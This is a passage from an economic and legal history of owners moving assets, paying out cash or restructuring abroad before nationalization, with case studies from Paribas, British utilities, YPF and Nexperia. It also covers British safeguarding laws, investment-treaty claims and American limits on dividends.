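Delors forced Moussa to announce that Paribas opposed the offer, but Pargesa bought 60 percent of Paribas-Suisse anyway. Paribas also lost control of its Belgian subsidiary that month. The company history places these sales before Mitterrand's election, but press reports from 1981 and a later parliamentary report place them in October.

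Paribas-Suisse held nearly 40 percent of the group's international assets, and in 1981 the group earned over 70 percent of its profit abroad. But the state recovered much of the control it had lost. The nationalization law took effect in February 1982. That month, according to a 1984 French Senate report, the nationalized parent held 47.5 percent of Paribas-Suisse and agreed with Pargesa to manage the bank jointly as equals. In May 1984 Pargesa agreed to sell Paribas another 22.5 percent, which brought Paribas's stake to 70 percent, though the two companies continued to manage the bank jointly. Paribas also remained the largest shareholder in the Belgian company, with 37 percent.

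Moussa's plan may have taken more control than wealth from the state. The sellers of Paribas-Suisse included other parts of the Paribas group, which the state was about to own. If Pargesa paid them a fair price, the group received money or securities of equal value for its shares in the Swiss bank.

French shareholders would have gained almost nothing from such a plan, because they typically got more in compensation than their shares had been worth. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale* (Fourcade, Chérioux and Dailly, 1981) put the compensation for shareholders of all the nationalized companies at about 35 billion francs, payable over fifteen years. But compensation goes to shareholders, and the managers who built a business may get none of it. White wrote that Moussa regarded the bank's success overseas as his own, so he may have been trying to save the business from state control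 rather than save money for its owners.

His warnings about foreign clients were partly right. The British bank S.G. Warburg ended its cross-shareholdings with Paribas in 1983. Malaysia did not allow banks owned by foreign states, so another nationalized French bank, Indosuez, had to reduce its business there to a 30 percent stake in a local company. But Paribas opened four foreign branches and six offices in roughly the first two years after the takeover, and the Senate report concluded that the bank had kept most of its relationships with foreign partners.

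Prime Minister Pierre Mauroy compared Moussa to the aristocrats who fled the French Revolution. The bank's board disowned Moussa, and he resigned on October 21. Three board members ran companies that the state was also about to take over, and Brooks reported that French business leaders feared the affair would strengthen the radicals in the government. Their position was much like that of the mining families, who face more risk when a neighbor pays out its cash. According to White, the government also tried to stop other parts of the group from escaping by placing the rest of Paribas under controls so tight that they came close to sequestration.

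On December 10 a group of Communist senators proposed an inquiry that would look for ways to annul the transfers (Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues, 1981, *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*). They accused the right of dragging out the parliamentary debate to give big business time for such transfers. The opposition had its own reasons to delay the bill, but almost five months did pass between the bill's arrival in parliament and the takeover.

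The government could not show that Moussa had broken the law by separating Paribas from its Swiss subsidiary, so it turned to an older case. In November 1980 customs officers had raided the bank and found details of 450 illegal Swiss accounts for its clients, along with evidence that it had smuggled gold coins to Canada for one of them. The bank would normally have settled such a case privately and paid a fine. But on November 9, 1981, the authorities charged Moussa and three senior staff with currency offenses and defrauding the client. White called the prosecution "an act of vengeance". A court acquitted Moussa in 1984 but convicted three of the bank's officers.

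Managers who move assets before a takeover therefore run a personal risk even if the move is legal, because an angry government can look for something else to charge them with. This risk adds to k, the cost of taking value out in the earlier formula, but managers bear it and shareholders may not.

### British power grids under foreign holding companies

National Grid and SSE owned much of Britain's gas and electricity networks. British networks earned at least 40 percent of each company's operating profit in 2018, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2019). The Labour Party promised in its 2017 manifesto to bring energy networks into public ownership, and by 2019 it had a detailed plan to divide control among national, regional and local bodies.

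In late November 2019, less than three weeks before a general election, SSE and National Grid confirmed that they had put British businesses under foreign holding companies. SSE had transferred the shares in its electricity networks to a new company in Switzerland, and National Grid had set up holding companies in Luxembourg and Hong Kong. The pipes, cables and staff stayed in Britain, and the same shareholders still owned the businesses through one more layer of holding companies.

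SSE told Reuters that the change brought no profit or tax advantages. National Grid described the change as part of its legal duty to protect shareholders, in a statement quoted in Powell's *UK Grid Dodges Labour Plans*.

Overseas ownership offered protection under investment treaties. If Parliament set a low price for a British company's networks, a British owner would normally have to challenge the price under British law. A Swiss owner might also be able to bring a claim before an international tribunal under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in energy. According to *UK Nationalisation*, a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, investors based in treaty countries would have the best chance of winning if the state paid less than market value. City AM's *National Grid and SSE shift to overseas ownership* noted that the moves could not prevent nationalization. Chapman (2019),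 in *Drastic action shows how worried electricity giants are about Labour's nationalisation plans*, wrote that the companies hoped to make Labour pay the full price rather than buy the shares at a discount.

Suppose a network is worth £10 billion and the government offers £7 billion, a compensation share of 0.7. If the owner has an even chance of winning the other £3 billion through a treaty claim, its expected compensation is £8.5 billion before legal costs, a share of 0.85. The government still gets the whole network but pays more for it on average.

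Treaty protection may leave the government with a healthier company, because an owner who trusts the treaty has less reason to pay out cash or skip repairs. If the chance of a takeover is 20 percent, an owner with a compensation share of 0.7 gains from taking money out if doing so costs less than 6 percent of the amount. With a share of 0.85, the limit falls to 3 percent. This assumes that a tribunal would count money left in the firm when calculating the full price.

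The value of the new protection is uncertain. Tribunals have rejected some claims from owners who restructured after a dispute had become foreseeable, and Labour's plan had been public for more than two years. In a statement reproduced in The Energyst's *Utilities take evasive action against nationalisation*, SSE called the Swiss company "an additional safeguard" and said it expected to receive fair value without the treaty. But SSE had reason to reassure its shareholders, so the statement may not reflect what it believed.

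The threat of legal action also mattered in the election campaign, because it suggested to voters that nationalization would be expensive. Utility Week's *McDonnell takes aim at ‘fat cats’ threatening legal action over nationalisation* reports that on December 4 Labour's shadow chancellor, John McDonnell, accused "fat cats" in the industry of scaremongering about lawsuits. Labour lost the election on December 12, so no tribunal had to decide whether the holding companies would have helped.

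### Portability, time and what the state lost

| | Could the asset leave? | Waiting period | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacardi | Yes: a name and a yeast strain | At most 21 months after Castro took power | Removed value from what the state took |
| German companies | Factories could not; the legal title to them could | About six years, if it began in 1936 and ended with the American seizures of 1942 | Disguised the owner and left a claim to payment |
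| Paribas | The subsidiaries were already abroad | Nine months from Mitterrand's election | Removed control, some of which the state later recovered |
| National Grid and SSE | No: only the ownership of the shares moved | Over two years from the 2017 manifesto, with no takeover | Strengthened a possible claim to compensation |

Bacardi's owners did the most lasting damage to what the state received, because they left it without the name or the yeast, both of which they could use just as well elsewhere. Some modern firms, such as the AI company Manus, which moved from China to Singapore in 2025, have little of value besides portable assets like these. An asset's location also matters. A Swiss bank is as hard to move as a power grid, but the French government could not send an official to take charge in Geneva, so it had to control the bank's shareholders.

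In these cases, firms with more time to prepare did not keep more of their assets. The German companies had years and still lost major American businesses, while Moussa got control of the Swiss bank away from the French state within months. He could act quickly because Paribas already had a Swiss bank to receive the assets and foreign partners willing to buy it. Bacardi had similarly spent decades building businesses that could use its name and yeast. The legal transfer can take days, but building a business abroad that can use the transferred assets takes much longer. An owner may do that for ordinary commercial reasons long before anyone mentions nationalization.

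Like the best-known dividend cases, these four are a poor guide to how often such moves happen or succeed. Bacardi's story is famous because the company prospered and publicizes it. A Cuban family that moved its trademark abroad and then went bankrupt would have had no company left to publicize the move. The ventures that Paribas set up in the late 1970s would probably be better known if the left had won that election.

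A fairer test would cover every firm named in the French bill of 1981: five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial companies. One of the financial companies was Paribas, whose Swiss and Belgian transfers caused a national scandal. The other, Suez, lost much more of its business, but the Senate report attributes this to the government, which split off several of Suez's banks. A researcher could check the accounts of the other 41 firms for subsidiaries that changed hands between May 1981 and February 1982. If the accounts show few such transfers, Paribas was an exception, and most French owners waited for their compensation.

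## Case histories in which the state accused the owner of stripping

A government that seizes a firm gains by accusing the owner of looting it. The accusation makes the seizure look like a rescue and can lower the compensation the government owes. Suppose a state takes a mine worth $100 million under a law that requires full payment. If the state persuades a court that the owners wrongly took out $30 million and owe it back, it pays only $70 million, whether or not the accusation is true.

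Owners have as much reason to deny stripping as the state has to allege it. The best evidence comes from people with no stake in the dispute, or from records made before it began. Dates also help, because an owner who stripped a firm before anyone considered seizing it was not responding to the threat of a takeover, though the stripping may have caused one.

### Chile's copper and Argentina's oil

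In July 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalize the country's largest copper mines. The American companies Anaconda and Kennecott had run the biggest ones for decades. In the late 1960s they had agreed to sell the state a majority share, and they still owned 49 percent. The government accused them of mining the richest ore first and neglecting upkeep. The companies denied both charges. An owner who expected to lose a mine might well do both, but mining companies that expect no takeover also prefer to start with the richest ore, because it brings in money soonest.

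Most of the money at stake was in a deduction for "excess profits," which did not depend on how the companies had mined. A constitutional amendment let President Allende subtract these profits from the companies' compensation. He counted any yearly profit since 1955 above 12 percent of a mine's book value as excessive, which came to $774 million. After this and some smaller deductions, the state owed the companies nothing for the three largest mines.

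The deduction could not have discouraged stripping during the waiting period, because it covered profits the companies had earned legally as far back as fifteen years before Allende's election.

Kennecott had prepared for trouble differently, by putting money into its mine and passing part of the possible loss to an insurer. In 1967 it sold the state 51 percent of the El Teniente mine for $80 million, lent that money to the mine for an expansion, and insured the loan with the American government.

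No neutral body ruled on the charge that Anaconda and Kennecott had mined badly. A special Chilean tribunal ruled in 1972 that it had no power to review Allende's figure for excess profits. In 1974 the military government that had overthrown him agreed to pay Anaconda about $253 million and Kennecott about $68 million. These settlements don't clear the companies, since the new government wanted to borrow abroad again and had no wish to defend Allende's policies. The statistical work on Chilean firms doesn't test the charge either, because it leaves both companies out.

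Nobody disputes that a great deal of cash left the Argentine oil company YPF. In 2008 the Spanish company Repsol, which owned almost all of YPF, sold 14.9 percent of it to the Petersen group, owned by Argentina's Eskenazi family, for about $2.2 billion. Banks and Repsol lent Petersen most of the price, and Petersen planned to repay them out of YPF's dividends. Repsol and Petersen therefore agreed that YPF would pay out 90 percent of its profits, plus special dividends of $850 million. YPF paid out more than it earned in both 2008 and 2009.

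Dividends were an expensive way to service Petersen's loan. Petersen held 14.9 percent of YPF, so for about every $15 it needed for its lenders, YPF had to pay another $85 to other shareholders, nearly all of it to Repsol.

In April 2012 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take 51 percent of YPF, all of it from Repsol. Her government said that Repsol had emptied the company by paying dividends instead of drilling. YPF's output had been falling for years, and in 2011 Argentina had begun to import more energy than it exported. Repsol blamed old fields, price controls and export taxes that kept producers from receiving much of the gain from high oil prices. It also pointed to the huge shale deposits it had recently found at Vaca Muerta. Output would have fallen under either explanation, so the production figures don't show which one is right.

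Petersen probably did not expect a seizure. It borrowed more money to raise its stake to about 25 percent in May 2011, eleven months before the announcement, and when the dividends stopped it could not repay its loans. Repsol's expectations are harder to judge. It had said that it wanted to depend less on Argentina, and both the sale and the dividends served that purpose. But it also lent Petersen part of the purchase price, with YPF shares as collateral, which would have been foolish if it thought a seizure was close. Most likely, Petersen needed the dividends to pay its debts, and Repsol, generally uneasy about Argentina, was glad to have them too. The government had reason to know this, since Fernández de Kirchner's husband and predecessor had welcomed the Eskenazis' purchase.

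Repsol demanded about $10.5 billion and settled in 2014 for $5 billion in Argentine bonds, before any arbitrators had ruled on whether it had stripped YPF. The later American lawsuits over the seizure concerned Argentina's failure to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares, not YPF's dividends.

### Gas storage, blast furnaces and uranium

On March 31, 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian state gas company Gazprom gave up its subsidiary Gazprom Germania, which owned gas traders and some of Germany's largest gas storage sites. Ownership passed to an obscure Russian company called Palmary, which ordered the subsidiary into liquidation. On April 4 the German government put its network regulator in charge of the subsidiary as trustee, on the grounds that the buyer needed official approval and that nobody knew who was behind it. The government took full ownership in November.

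Germany's accusation needed less proof than most because the transfer and the liquidation order were on record. Only Gazprom's motive was unclear, and the company did not explain it. The German press had just reported that ministers were considering nationalizing the subsidiary, so Gazprom may have been reacting to that threat. If so, it hastened the takeover, as the mine owners in the earlier example do when they provoke the state by paying a public dividend.

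The British government took control of British Steel's Scunthorpe works in April 2025, though the Chinese company Jingye remained the owner. In March, Jingye had said the works were losing £700,000 a day and had begun consulting on closure. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then told Parliament that Jingye had refused to order enough raw materials and meant to cancel existing orders. A blast furnace has to run continuously, because iron that cools inside can ruin it. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day that let ministers run the works.

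Any owner who has decided to close a furnace stops buying coal for it. Jingye's conduct would have destroyed the furnaces, but Jingye gained only the savings from it. The closure plan led to the takeover, and heavy losses are enough to explain Jingye's conduct without any fear of nationalization.

In Niger the dispute was over shares of output. The French company Orano owned 63.4 percent of the uranium mine Somaïr, and the state owned the rest. When the military government nationalized the mine in June 2025, it said that Orano had taken about 86 percent of the uranium produced since 1971. Even if that figure is right, it does not show that Orano took more than its share of the value. That depends on the price Orano paid, because buying extra uranium is tunneling only if the buyer pays the mine less than the market price.

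The timing also makes a last-minute rush to take value out of the mine implausible. Orano had announced in December 2024, six months before the nationalization, that it no longer controlled the mine's operations, and uranium was piling up at the site because the company could not export it. In September 2025 an international tribunal ordered Niger not to sell that stock while Orano's claim was pending. In late November a convoy carried uranium away from the mine, and Niger said it was offering its uranium on the world market. By then Orano was complaining that disputed assets were being removed.

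### What was leaving Nexperia

The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia is a closer parallel for technology firms, because much of what its owner allegedly moved was know-how. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

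Zhang was under pressure from two governments. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist, and in September 2025 it extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries such as Nexperia. Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) describes reports that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would escape the restrictions only if Zhang left and the company moved further from Wingtech. Nexperia had also, on its own initiative, been discussing security concerns with the Dutch economy ministry since late 2023. Zhang therefore had reason to fear losing his position, but this doesn't show that he expected the Dutch state to seize the company.

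Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister at the time, later gave parliament a timeline in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025). He wrote that the ministry was first warned on September 18 that money, technology and intellectual property had improperly gone to a foreign company that Zhang controlled and mostly owned, outside the Nexperia group. He also described advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European plants and laboratories once enough had moved.

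On September 30, twelve days after the first warnings, Karremans used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself a veto over harmful decisions at Nexperia, without taking the shares. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) explains that the order left normal production alone and could last at most a year. He kept the order secret until it leaked on October 12, so the owner had no announced deadline to act before.

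Journalists supplied most of the detail. Reuters' *Dutch government took control of Nexperia over fears it was being gutted* relied on four people in The Hague who knew the government's thinking. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) relied on people close to the situation. IO+'s *Nexperia funds misused to prop up CEO’s China venture* (2025) summarized reporting by the Dutch newspaper NRC on Nexperia's orders from WingSkySemi, a struggling Shanghai chip factory owned by Zhang.

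| | What Zhang allegedly did or planned | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Had already sent chip designs and machine settings from Manchester to a plant in China | Reuters |
| Patents | Planned to transfer them from the Netherlands to China | Bloomberg |
| Equipment | Planned to ship machines from Germany and Britain | Bloomberg; Reuters names the Hamburg plant |
| Staff | Planned to lay off 40 percent of European employees and close a research site in Munich | Reuters |
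| Money | Tried to make Nexperia order $200 million of wafers from WingSkySemi in a year when it needed $70 million to $80 million | IO+ |

If these reports are right, the assets that were easiest to move went first. Zhang could copy designs and settings without stopping a production line, while the machines were still in Hamburg when the Dutch government stepped in. The government could veto moving the machines, but it could not recover files that had already been copied. The Manchester plant would still have its designs but would no longer be the only place able to use them, and that loss would grow once a cheaper plant in China could make the same chips.

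No one reported a plan to move the engineers. Machine settings record part of what a plant's staff have learned by trial and error, so a company that has the settings may need fewer of the people who worked them out. The reported layoffs are consistent with a plan to transfer the knowledge and then dismiss those people, but also with ordinary cost-cutting.

The accounts differ on who was to benefit. The sources quoted by Reuters said the Manchester secrets went to a plant owned by Wingtech, while the minister described the recipient as a company owned mostly by Zhang. If the secrets went to Wingtech, its shareholders kept whatever Nexperia lost. If they went to Zhang's own company, Wingtech's shareholders lost along with the Dutch, and the transfer was tunneling that could have paid Zhang even without a government threat.

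The wafer orders look most like tunneling. They would have given a factory that was short of customers about $120 million more than Nexperia needed to spend. On September 4, according to IO+, Zhang transferred the banking powers of three finance executives, including the chief financial officer, to three people with no particular financial experience. Stockpiling wafers ahead of expected sanctions might be sensible, but it would not explain why he took banking powers from the people who checked the payments.

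### The owner's answer and the court's findings

Wingtech and Zhang answered in court in January 2026. IO+'s *Nexperia planned to sell some European fabs, lawyer reveals* (2026) reported that Zhang's lawyer confirmed a secret plan, Project Rainbow, which examined selling the Hamburg and Manchester plants to reduce the risk that the United States would blacklist Nexperia. The lawyer said Zhang had dropped the idea as unrealistic, but acknowledged that Nexperia had cut back in Europe and moved activities and systems to China, and that other executives had not known of the plan.

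The owners' lawyers also said the Dutch intervention had "blindsided" Wingtech, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. If that is true, Zhang was not trying to keep assets from a Dutch takeover, but he may still have been moving them out of reach of American sanctions, or out of a company he expected to stop running.

The closest thing to an independent finding comes from the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies. Some of Nexperia's directors applied to it on October 1, the day after the minister's order. It suspended Zhang almost at once. After a hearing the following week, it appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court's preliminary reasons were that Nexperia had not made the governance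 changes it promised the state, and that its very large orders from a company in which Zhang had a stake pointed to a conflict of interest.

The court went further in February 2026 and ordered a full investigation. According to Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues because sanctions were coming, had stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry, and had restricted the powers of European managers. These findings support the charge about the wafer orders and make a hurried change of plan likely. The published summary does not mention the designs, patents or machines, so the part of the accusation that matters most to other technology firms still rests on claims by the minister and unnamed sources.

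The court found good reason to doubt how Zhang ran the company, which is the test for starting an investigation. It has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement.

The directors who brought the case had a stake in it, since Zhang had been trying to push out the European management. Karremans wrote in a letter dated December 3 (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025) that the state had joined the proceedings and supported the directors' requests, because the measures they sought would also reduce the danger that had led to his order. Wingtech alleged in its appeal that he had sought to influence the court unfairly, according to The Edge Singapore. But Nexperia's works council, which represents employees, also joined the case, and the judges said that the minister's order played no role in their February decision. Their findings deserve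 more weight than his accusation, though the government was involved in the case they decided.

### The larger loss came after the takeover

On October 4, four days after the Dutch order, China blocked exports of Nexperia's products. Production of most Nexperia chips starts in Europe, but about 70 percent of them go to China for packaging before sale. Carmakers, including Honda and Volkswagen, slowed or paused production. Karremans suspended his order in November 2025 after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in force.

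By then Nexperia had begun to split in two. Its managers in Europe stopped supplying wafers to its Chinese plants, which stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands and looked for wafers elsewhere. Nexperia accused the Chinese units of misappropriating company seals, which serve as signatures in China, and of opening unauthorized bank accounts. It stopped counting five Chinese subsidiaries as part of the group from October 1, 2025, and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Those losses were nearly ten times the disputed part of the wafer orders.

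The two sums measure different things, and nobody has put a monetary value on the designs from Manchester. Still, the comparison suggests that state intervention can cost a firm more than the stripping it was meant to stop when half of the production line is in a country that sides with the owner. Wingtech suffered too, as its revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026 and its shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value that year by mid-November.

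Each side has since sued in the courts most likely to help it. Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May 2026, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control, and the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese units in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion. It accuses them of building a separate supply chain in China to compete with it, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Wingtech denies the claims.

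Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court also granted an injunction to protect Nexperia's intellectual property in the European Union. Nexperia could use its European rights against chips that its former plants make, just as Bacardi used its foreign trademarks to keep Cuba's rum out of other markets, but neither company could stop production at the plant it had lost.

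On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ruled that Wingtech's conduct was an "abuse of law" that undermined the chamber's earlier decisions. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw part of the Dongguan lawsuit, including a demand for all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China.

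The same ruling lets the court's appointees look for investors who might buy a minority or a majority of Nexperia. Wingtech says the appointees had proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else, which it rejected as "expropriation". The appointees deny wanting to expropriate anyone and say they are not now preparing to sell a majority. Wingtech still legally owns the shares but can't vote them. It has said it could bring a claim under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). If Wingtech loses its majority, the value of such a claim may depend on whether Zhang stripped the company. The court's investigators are best placed to find out, but the court does not normally publish their reports.

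## Laws written to stop value leaving before a takeover

The Dutch minister could act on Nexperia in secret, but a government that needs a new law can rarely surprise owners, because they can read the bill during the months it may spend in parliament. Some legislators have therefore added safeguarding clauses, which cancel or penalize transfers that owners made while the bill was pending, or even before it was drafted. These clauses are good evidence that legislators feared such transfers, but not that owners made them.

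### British safeguards from coal to shipbuilding

Britain's Labour Party won the election of July 1945 on a program that included nationalizing the coal mines. Parliament passed the law in July 1946, and the state took over on January 1, 1947. The law was retroactive. If a coal company had sold, leased or diverted mining property after January 1, 1946, the new National Coal Board could take the property as if it had not done so. Anyone who objected had to prove that the deal was ordinary business and had no connection with nationalization or the expectation of it. The Board therefore did not have to prove the owners' motives, which is usually difficult.

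The cutoff date for contracts was earlier, August 1, 1945, less than a week after Labour's election victory. The Board could refuse to take on any contract signed since then that was unnecessary or imprudent, such as a long lease of overpriced wagons from an affiliate.

In October 1946 the fuel minister, Emanuel Shinwell, warned that people who made doubtful deals with coal companies did so "at their own risk", according to Hansard (1946), the official record of Parliament. The warning probably mattered most to buyers, because someone who may have to hand over a coal-washing plant after paying for it will offer less, and the seller then takes less value out.

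The coal law did not limit dividends because owners gained nothing by paying cash out early. The state took the mines and machinery but left cash and investments with the old companies.

Under the 1949 steel law, the state acquired the shares of whole companies, so it also got their cash. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 2 May 1949* (1949) lists clauses to stop companies transferring steelworks, to recover assets they had already transferred, and to deal with the "dissipation" of assets through payments to shareholders.

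Members of Parliament were already watching steel dividends in February 1949, when the government reported that 26 of 41 public steel companies due for nationalization had raised their dividends since 1945 (Hansard, 1949). The Lilleshall Company, for example, paid nothing for 1945 and 40 percent of its shares' face value for 1947. But 1945 was the last year of the war, and the list included no companies outside the steel industry for comparison. And as the takeover approached, 13 of the 16 companies with comparable figures for 1947 and 1948 left their dividend unchanged, perhaps because the government had asked all companies to hold dividends down.

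Labour returned to power in 1974, planning to take over the main aircraft makers and shipbuilders. The *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* passed three years later, with unusually thorough safeguards against owners taking value out before the takeover.

| What owners might do | How the Act dealt with it | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ordinary dividends | Capped them at the year's profit or the last full year's dividend before October 29, 1974, whichever was lower; directors owed the state the excess | March 17, 1975 |
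| Pay special dividends, return capital or redeem shares early | Let a tribunal order directors to make good the state's loss | March 17, 1975 |
| Transfer patents, designs, trademarks or know-how | Let the state take them from whoever now held them, at market price, if it needed them to run the industry | July 31, 1974 for ships; November 4, 1974 for aircraft |
| Sign wasteful contracts | Let the company cancel them | The same 1974 dates |
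| Sell or lease out a factory or shipyard | Made the deal void unless a minister approved it | None given |
| Lend money to the company instead of buying its shares | Let ministers treat loans from the parent company as shares | None given |

The last rule dealt with parent companies' loans to their shipyards. A nationalized company normally still owes its debts, so a parent that had lent to its shipyard could have demanded full repayment from the state, on top of compensation for its shares.

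The Act needed strict limits on payouts partly because it fixed the price so early. It based compensation on share values over the six months from September 1973, before Labour took office. Shareholders would get the same payment whether or not the company still had its cash, so the compensation share, c, was zero for any extra pound left in the company. Some owners later complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this price ignored years of growth in their profits, but they lost in 1986. The Act also included the remedy that follows from the earlier arithmetic. Ministers could approve a special dividend in return for lower compensation, if holders of three quarters of the affected shares agreed.

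Owners have less reason to take money out before a takeover if the state has the power to recover it. Let p be the chance of a takeover, q the chance that the state recovers the money if the takeover happens, k the cost of taking out a dollar, and c the compensation owners would receive for each dollar left in the firm. A dollar taken out is then worth 1 − k − pq, and taking it out pays only if k is below p(1 − c − q). If a takeover is 60 percent likely and there is no compensation, owners will accept a cost of up to 60 cents per dollar when the state cannot recover the money, but only up to 15 cents when the state has a 75 percent chance of recovering it.

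Making directors personally liable probably deters them more than this formula implies. Suppose a director owns 1 percent of a shipbuilder that pays an unlawful special dividend of £20 million. The director receives £200,000 but could owe the state up to £20 million, while the other shareholders keep their money.

The safeguards still left gaps. Labour had promised both takeovers in its manifesto of February 1974, so a company had about a year to pay a special dividend before the limits began. The power over know-how could give the state the right to use a design, but it could not remove that knowledge from a foreign affiliate that had already copied the design. The Dutch government had the same problem at Nexperia.

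It is unclear whether a tribunal ever ordered a director to repay money under these clauses. If none did, it could be because the clauses worked, owners never planned to strip their companies, or officials failed to notice when owners did so. Parliament repealed the safeguarding sections of the *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* in 2004 as part of a general clear-out of old laws.

The same Labour government also worried about sales to foreigners. The *Industry Act 1975* let ministers stop people outside Britain from gaining control of manufacturers, and take the companies over if necessary.

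### Venezuela's rule on worn-out equipment

Venezuela's reversion law of 1971 was meant to stop owners from letting equipment decay, which the British clauses hardly addressed. Most oil concessions were due to end in 1983, when the state would receive the companies' wells, pipelines and other equipment without payment. The law made clear that this included property outside the concession areas. It also required the companies to keep everything in working order and to pay into a fund that the government could use if they did not. A decree later that year required them to submit their exploration, production and sales plans for approval.

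Rules like these can protect existing equipment, but they discourage owners from buying more. A pipeline built in 1972 to last 22 years would have served its owner for only 11 before the state took it without compensation. The law did not visibly reduce the companies' capital spending, but they had already cut it deeply years before. Requiring maintenance also could not make them look for new oil.

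The state took over the industry at the end of 1975 instead of waiting until 1983. It paid about $1 billion, roughly the depreciated value of the companies' property in their accounts. An owner would therefore have received little for ten-year-old pumps, however well it had maintained them, so the government needed to require maintenance as well as pay compensation.

### Owners who go looking for a treaty

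Owners can also try to raise the price the state must pay by moving their holding company to a country with an investment treaty, as National Grid and SSE did in 2019. Parliaments can't easily ban this in time, but the tribunals that hear treaty claims can deny owners any benefit from the move.

Venezuela let foreign oil companies back in during the 1990s, and in 2004 it raised the royalty on one of ExxonMobil's projects. In 2005 and 2006 ExxonMobil put its Venezuelan businesses under a new Dutch holding company, which brought them under a treaty between Venezuela and the Netherlands. The government nationalized the projects in 2007. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), the tribunal ruled that a company may restructure to protect itself against future disputes, but that doing so for a dispute it already has is an abuse. ExxonMobil could therefore claim for the nationalization but not for the earlier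 royalty increase. It won about $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review committee annulled most of the award in 2017.

The tobacco company Philip Morris restructured too late to secure treaty protection. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. Ten months later, Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to an affiliate in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. The law passed in November 2011, and the affiliate claimed that Australia had expropriated its trademarks. In 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case. It held that a company abuses the treaty system if it restructures when there is already a reasonable prospect of the measure it later challenges, and that Philip Morris had moved the business mainly to gain treaty protection.

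The Philip Morris test is stricter because an owner can fail it if the dispute was foreseeable when it moved, even if the dispute had not yet begun. ExxonMobil might have failed it, since by 2006 it had reason to expect more trouble from a government that had already raised its royalties. For any owner that moves during a waiting period, proof that it expected a takeover would explain the move but could also defeat its claim. SSE could have argued that a nationalization plan is only a possibility until the party behind it wins an election. The government could have replied that SSE had taken the plan seriously enough to set up a company in Switzerland.

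The treaty route looks even narrower for an American AI company. The United States has no investment treaty of this kind with Britain, Switzerland or the Netherlands, and a company that moved now would be moving after the Sanders bill and months of public talk about government stakes.

### What American law already blocks

The United States has no general law against stripping a company before a takeover, but older rules limit how much a company may pay its owners. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where a company may pay dividends out of its surplus, which is its assets minus its debts and stated capital. Stated capital can be tiny, and directors may count assets at their current value instead of what the company paid for them. A company with assets worth $1,000 million, debts of $300 million and stated capital of $1 million could therefore pay out up to $699 million,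 even if it had never made a profit. A company with no surplus can still pay dividends from recent profits.

Buybacks face a similar limit. Directors who break these rules deliberately or carelessly are personally liable for six years, though they have a defense if they relied in good faith on experts. The rules exist to protect creditors, so a rich company with few debts can pay out almost all its cash without breaking them.

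Fraudulent-transfer law also protects creditors. It lets them recover property that a debtor transferred to cheat them, or transferred for too little when it was insolvent or about to become so. In most states they can challenge transfers made up to four years earlier. If the mining family borrowed $60 million against the mine, paid itself a dividend and left the mine unable to repay, the lender could sue the family for the money. But a government that expects to take shares is not yet owed anything, and a solvent company that pays a large dividend has not cheated its creditors.

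The state would be in a stronger position against tunneling. If a chief executive had made a company overpay an affiliate, whoever controlled the company after the takeover could have it sue that executive. Nexperia is trying something like this in its Dutch lawsuit against Zhang. A new owner has much less to sue over when a company openly declares a dividend and pays all shareholders on the same terms.

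### How the price changes the incentive

The Constitution's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Courts normally use the market value at the time, ignoring changes that the government's own project caused. If talk of a seizure had pushed a company's shares from $10 to $6, its owners could argue for $10. The government would also need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without the approval of Congress.

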